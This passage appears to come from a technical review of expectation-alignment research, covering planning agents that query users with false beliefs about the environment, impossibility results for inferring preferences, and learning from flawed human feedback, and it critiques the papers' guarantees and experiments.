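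Mechergui and Sreedharan also did not measure how many expectations their own method broke. They report that it is guaranteed to break none, but the guarantee is false with the goal constraint as printed, so a count would have been a useful check. The experiments show that the method can handle small grids within four minutes and with few questions, but they are not good evidence that it outperforms either of its rivals.

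### What the guarantee assumes

With the repaired constraints, the argument for the guarantee is sound. Every real goal and forbidden state starts out as a candidate. The agent drops a candidate only when the user says it does not matter, and the final policy satisfies all the requirements that remain. But the argument assumes that the user answers truthfully and foresees every optimal policy, and that the agent knows the user's model.

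A user can answer the agent's questions honestly and still mislead it if they are wrong about the environment. In the corridor example, the user still believes the corridor is open, so when the robot asks whether it needs to go there, they may say yes, meaning only that this is the way to the goal. The agent would treat the answer as a fixed requirement and report that there is no solution, even if the user would have been happy with the rug route. The opposite mistake is worse. If a user dismisses a question about the vase because they think the robot can't get near it, the robot may go near it.

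Each question also covers only one state, so the robot has to ask about each rug cell separately. Zhang and colleagues ask about features instead, so one question about whether the rug may get dirty would cover both cells.

The second assumption matters most when the user's model has many equally good policies. In an open grid with the start and goal in opposite corners, every cell lies on some shortest path. No cell is a candidate forbidden state, so the agent concludes that the user doesn't object to any of them. But a real user may have pictured one path and never considered that another, equally short, runs past a vase.

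The appendix to the paper relaxes this assumption with a noisy-rational model of the user, in which better policies are more likely but any policy is possible:

p(π) ∝ exp(β × Vᵖ(π))

Here Vᵖ(π) is the total discounted reward that the policy π earns from the start state in the user's model, and β measures how rational the user is. At β = 0 all policies are equally likely, and as β grows, probability concentrates on the policies with the highest value. The agent considers every policy whose probability is above a threshold, which is equivalent to setting a minimum Vᵖ(π). It does not know which of these policies the user had in mind, so a state is a candidate forbidden state if at least one of them avoids it, and a candidate goal if at least one of them visits it.

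The program for candidate goals has another error. A state counts as a candidate whenever the program has a solution, but no constraint requires the policy to visit that state, so every state passes. Adding that constraint helps little, because a linear program can mix policies. A policy that almost always takes the best route and rarely goes elsewhere still earns nearly the maximum, so almost any state the agent can reach becomes a candidate goal.

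The guarantee still holds, because larger candidate sets still contain the real goals and forbidden states, but the user must answer more questions. In the corridor example, suppose the threshold admits the corridor route but not the rug route. The rug and vase cells are then candidates for both sets. The agent cannot both visit and avoid a cell, so its first round of questions would cover at least six cells instead of three. Mechergui and Sreedharan report no experiments with this extension.

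The third assumption, that the agent knows the user's model, matters most. Suppose the robot wrongly thinks the user knows that the corridor is blocked. The rug route is optimal in that model, so the rug cells become candidate goals, and the robot crosses the rug without asking. One way to loosen the assumption is to plan for a set of possible user models, as *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) does.

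## What if the user states only a goal, or the agent does not know what the user believes?

People often just tell an agent what they want done, which gives it less information than a reward function would. In *Goal Alignment*, their 2024 AAAI paper, Mechergui and Sreedharan make up for this by having the user suggest a plan as well. They still assume that the agent knows the user's model. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* drops that assumption, but it also starts from a stated goal.

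### A plan the agent cannot follow

A user asks a household robot for tea. The nearest tea leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, and the robot would use those if it took the shortest route to a cup of tea. But the user also tells it to fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The user does not know that the robot cannot climb ladders. The robot can't follow these instructions, but it can simulate them in the user's model to find out what end state the user expects.

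In this setting, a state is a list of true facts, such as "the tea is made". Each action requires certain facts and makes others true or false, and nothing is random. Every action costs 1, so the cost of a plan is its number of steps. A goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. If G is the stated goal, G\* the true goal and S the end state that the plan would reach in the user's model, then

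G ⊆ G\* ⊆ S

The user wants everything they asked for, and their plan would achieve everything they want if their model were true. The agent must find a plan that achieves G\* in its own model while asking as few questions as possible. Deciding whether a given number of questions is enough is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the problem's size.

In the tea example, S contains the good leaves, but also a ladder beside the cupboard and a robot that has climbed it. The robot does not know which of these facts the user cares about. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that asking "is tea all you need?" would not help, because people leave out things they cannot imagine being otherwise, such as that tea should be made with water. The robot therefore asks about single facts, such as whether the user would mind tea made without water.

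### Which question to ask first

The robot first estimates how likely each fact f is to belong to the true goal:

p(f ∈ G\*) ∝ exp(−β × |cost of the user's plan − cost of the best plan for G plus f|)

It calculates both costs in the user's model. As in the noisy-rational model, β measures how rational the user is, and the experiments set it to 1. The idea is that people take detours for a reason. Suppose the user believes that the robot could make tea from the poor leaves in two steps, but proposes the five-step plan with the ladder. These are the weights for four facts in the expected end state:

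| Fact | Steps in the best plan for tea plus this fact | Difference from the user's plan | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tea is made from good leaves | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot has climbed the ladder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The ladder is beside the cupboard | 4 | 1 | 0.37 |
| The tea is made with water | 2 | 3 | 0.05 |

Water gets the lowest weight because it does nothing to explain the detour, even though the user would surely insist on it. The formula gives more weight to what the user went out of their way to get than to what they took for granted. However, the weights affect only the order of the questions, so the robot does not ignore the water.

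The value of a question also depends on what the answer would settle. It is p × V(yes) + (1 − p) × V(no), where V estimates how likely the robot is to know, after that answer, whether the task can be done. If the robot can never make f true, V(yes) is 1, because a yes would show that the task is impossible. The robot asks the most valuable question first and stops in one of three situations:

- The user wants a fact that the robot cannot bring about, so there is no solution.
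- The robot cannot achieve the stated goal and all the confirmed facts together, so again there is no solution.
- A single plan achieves the stated goal, the confirmed facts and every fact the robot has not asked about, so the robot follows it.

The last rule reduces the number of questions the agent asks the user, but it can lead to pointless work. A robot that can carry a ladder but not climb it may put the ladder beside the cupboard just because the user's plan had it there, and then make the tea without using it.

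According to the formula, the robot should ask about climbing the ladder first. If the user answers no, the questioning should end, because the robot can achieve everything else. But Mechergui and Sreedharan report an average of 4.2 questions over ten runs of this example, with a maximum of eight. Asking about eight facts in random order until the ladder came up would take 4.5 questions on average, so the ordering does not seem to have helped much here.

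### Twenty-five planning problems

For the main test, they took five problems from each of five International Planning Competition domains. They deleted one random fact from each goal and gave the robot the rest. To create the user's model, they randomly removed some of the conditions that actions require and some of the facts that actions make false, so the imagined user thought the robot's job was easier than it was. A program answered the questions.

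| Domain | Problems solved without a question | Average questions in the others (number possible) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0 of 5 | 6.4 (7), 2.6 (3), 5.9 (7), 3.8 (4), 7.3 (8) |
| Driverlog | 4 of 5 | 14.1 (23) |
| Elevators | 3 of 5 | 14 (25), 6.7 (24) |
| Logistics | 2 of 5 | 10.8 (12), 9.8 (12), 10.3 (12) |
| Rover | 4 of 5 | 29.3 (55) |

The robot solved 13 of the 25 problems without asking anything, which means it could reproduce the user's entire expected end state. An agent without the user's model could not have worked out that state, so this is a benefit of modelling the user. But these 13 problems do not test how the robot chooses questions. In the other 12, it asked 63% of all possible questions.

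Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that the gains in Blocksworld were small because its end states contain few facts. Logistics does not fit this explanation well, since its two problems with 13 possible questions needed none, while the three with 12 needed about ten each.

The only baseline was a robot that asks about everything. A more useful one would have asked in random order, with the same stopping rules. If a single fact stands in the way, a random order takes (n + 1)/2 questions on average, where n is the number of possible questions. That gives 28 for the hard Rover problem, 13 for the harder Elevators problem and 12 for Driverlog, slightly fewer than the tested robot asked. A random order would do worse if the robot had to rule out several facts, so its formula for choosing questions may still have helped, but the published results do not show that it did.

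### States the user thinks are unavoidable

The 2025 paper relies on what the user would consider unavoidable, so it does not need a plan from the user. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. They do not know that the city has a metro, so they expect to cross the river and walk through the centre, and they may be looking forward to both. They mention neither because, as far as they know, there is no other way to get there. An agent that sends them by metro reaches the stated goal, but the tourist misses the river crossing and the walk.

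*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* assumes that any unstated subgoal is a bottleneck in the user's model, meaning a state that every path to the goal passes through. To test whether a state is a bottleneck, the agent plans with a large penalty for entering it and a small reward for reaching the goal. If the best plan still has a positive total reward, it reaches the goal without entering the state, so the state is not a bottleneck.

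This test is narrower than the one in the expectation alignment algorithm, where a candidate goal is any state that all the *optimal* policies visit. The narrower test doesn't require the user to foresee the best policy, but the agent overlooks more. In the blocked-corridor example, the user also knows about the routes over the rug and past the vase, so the corridor is not a bottleneck. The method has no forbidden states either, so the robot would cross the rug without asking.

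The agent knows only a set of models that the user might have. It finds the bottlenecks in each model and treats them all as possible subgoals. If it can pass through every bottleneck on its way to the goal, it does so without asking the user. Otherwise, it works out which combinations it can achieve and then plans its questions.

That planning problem is itself a Markov decision process. Its states record which subgoals the user has confirmed or ruled out, its actions are questions, and every question carries a large penalty. The agent assumes that yes and no are equally likely. It stops asking when it can achieve all the subgoals the user has not ruled out, or when it cannot achieve all the confirmed ones. The best strategy is to ask first about the bottlenecks the agent can never reach. The agent has to ask about these anyway, since a yes would show that the task is impossible and a no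 would remove an obstacle.

The strategy is optimal for this decision process, but the process doesn't use everything a yes reveals. A subgoal must be a bottleneck in the user's real model, so each yes also rules out every candidate model in which that state is not a bottleneck. Suppose that in one candidate model the tourist thinks a bridge is the only way across the river, and in another the tourist thinks a tunnel is. If the tourist says they want to cross the bridge, the agent no longer needs to ask about the tunnel, but the query process does not make this inference.

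The method also depends heavily on which candidate models the agent considers. The paper notes that an agent with no information could consider every conceivable model. But for any state, there is some conceivable model in which all routes pass through it, so every state would be a possible subgoal. The method needs fewer questions only if the agent knows a good deal about what the user might believe. If the candidates don't include the user's real model, the agent may miss a subgoal.

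The experiments used grid worlds with simulated users. On 8×8 grids, the planned strategy took an average of 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 for asking about everything. The exception was Four Rooms, where both took 3.2. On 6×6 grids, the planned strategy saved 13% to 40%, but the statistical evidence for these savings was weak. Each setting had only three trials. Pruning the search on the 8×8 grids took 308 to 325 seconds.

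The figure of 11.6 is hard to interpret because the paper also reports an average of 5.8 bottlenecks on these grids, exactly half that number. The ratio is the same in Four Rooms (1.6 bottlenecks and 3.2 questions). If 5.8 is the total number of bottlenecks to ask about, one question for each would be enough, and the reduction in questions would fall from 72% to about 45%.

### Can an agent learn what someone believes?

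Ideally the agent would learn the user's model by watching them, but behaviour depends on both wants and beliefs. Someone who presses the left switch may want the safe state and wrongly believe that left leads there, or they may want the unsafe state and know that left leads to it. A reward of one point for pressing left is just as ambiguous.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. So even perfect knowledge of what someone does rules out no reward function, and watching them in more environments may not help.

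Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. "This person values doing exactly what they do" adds almost nothing to the description, while a realistic account of someone's wants and mistakes adds a lot. Simplicity also cannot distinguish the right account from one in which the person wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they reason that it cannot get from observation alone.

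Economists have the same problem when they infer preferences from choices. By a formula in Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person's complete behaviour on a 4×4 grid with four moves determines 48 numbers, but their preferences and beliefs contain 1,073 unknowns. Economists usually solve this by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about how the world works are correct. Expectation alignment rejects this assumption.

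It is easier to infer what people believe when we know what they want. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players, who we can safely assume want to win. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, researchers could work out from their serves how they thought each serve direction affected their chances. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses a similar idea, learning how behaviour relates to rewards from tasks where the rewards are known. Rawat and Rust note, however, that there is little work on telling wrong beliefs apart from poor reasoning.

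The planning methods above avoid the impossibility result by making normative assumptions. They assume that the user answers truthfully, that the stated goal is part of the true one, and that the real user's model is known or among the candidates. None of these can be deduced from behaviour, but they are much weaker than assuming that people have correct beliefs. The agent also doesn't need to identify the user's exact model if all the candidates lead to the same acceptable plan.

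Oddly, none of the methods has the agent ask users what they believe, only what they want. In the switch example, asking "Which switch do you think is the safe one?" would expose the mistake at once.

### Feedback from people who miss things

False beliefs also distort people's ratings of an AI system's work, and Lang and Forré have examined what can be recovered from such ratings. In their framework, a person rates something by adding up the values of the features they believe it has. In one example, an evaluator checks code for security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Only one of the four pieces of code she sees has a vulnerability, and she misses it. Her ratings therefore contain no information about vulnerabilities, so a reward function that favours them fits her feedback as well as the correct one does.

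Suppose she also rates a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that she does notice. She gives it −3 and gave the earlier piece 2, and both are otherwise just valid code. A system that knows what she noticed can subtract 2 from −3 and conclude that she values a vulnerability at −5, even though she never discovers her earlier mistake. Lang and Forré's proof requires her beliefs to be varied enough, which here means that she must notice each kind of problem at least some of the time.

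The system still has to know what she noticed. Lang and Forré relax this requirement through what they call covering, which replaces her unknown belief model with a more flexible one that can represent all the same values and ratings. If the flexible model leaves no ambiguity, it gives the right answer. But added flexibility never reduces ambiguity and may increase it, much as an agent has more to ask about when it considers a larger set of candidate user models.

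Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a capable language model, using its internal representations as the features. To imitate the evaluator's blind spots, they would prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. The system would learn the evaluator's values from the weakened version's representations of the work and apply them to the full version's representations. They call the imitation step the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it.

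### What users expect of language models

*Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, introduces ExpectBench, a benchmark of user expectations extracted from real conversations. It finds that current models struggle both to anticipate what users hope to get from them and to provide it. The paper's method, LENS, has a model consider these expectations before responding, which consistently improved the results.

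Despite its title, ExpectBench uses "expectation alignment" in a different sense from Mechergui and Sreedharan's framework. In ExpectBench, an expectation is what someone hopes to find in a response, whereas in the framework it is an outcome that the user thinks their instructions will produce, given what they believe about the agent. A model can disappoint a user who understands its abilities well, so the benchmark results do not measure how often false beliefs cause the disappointment.
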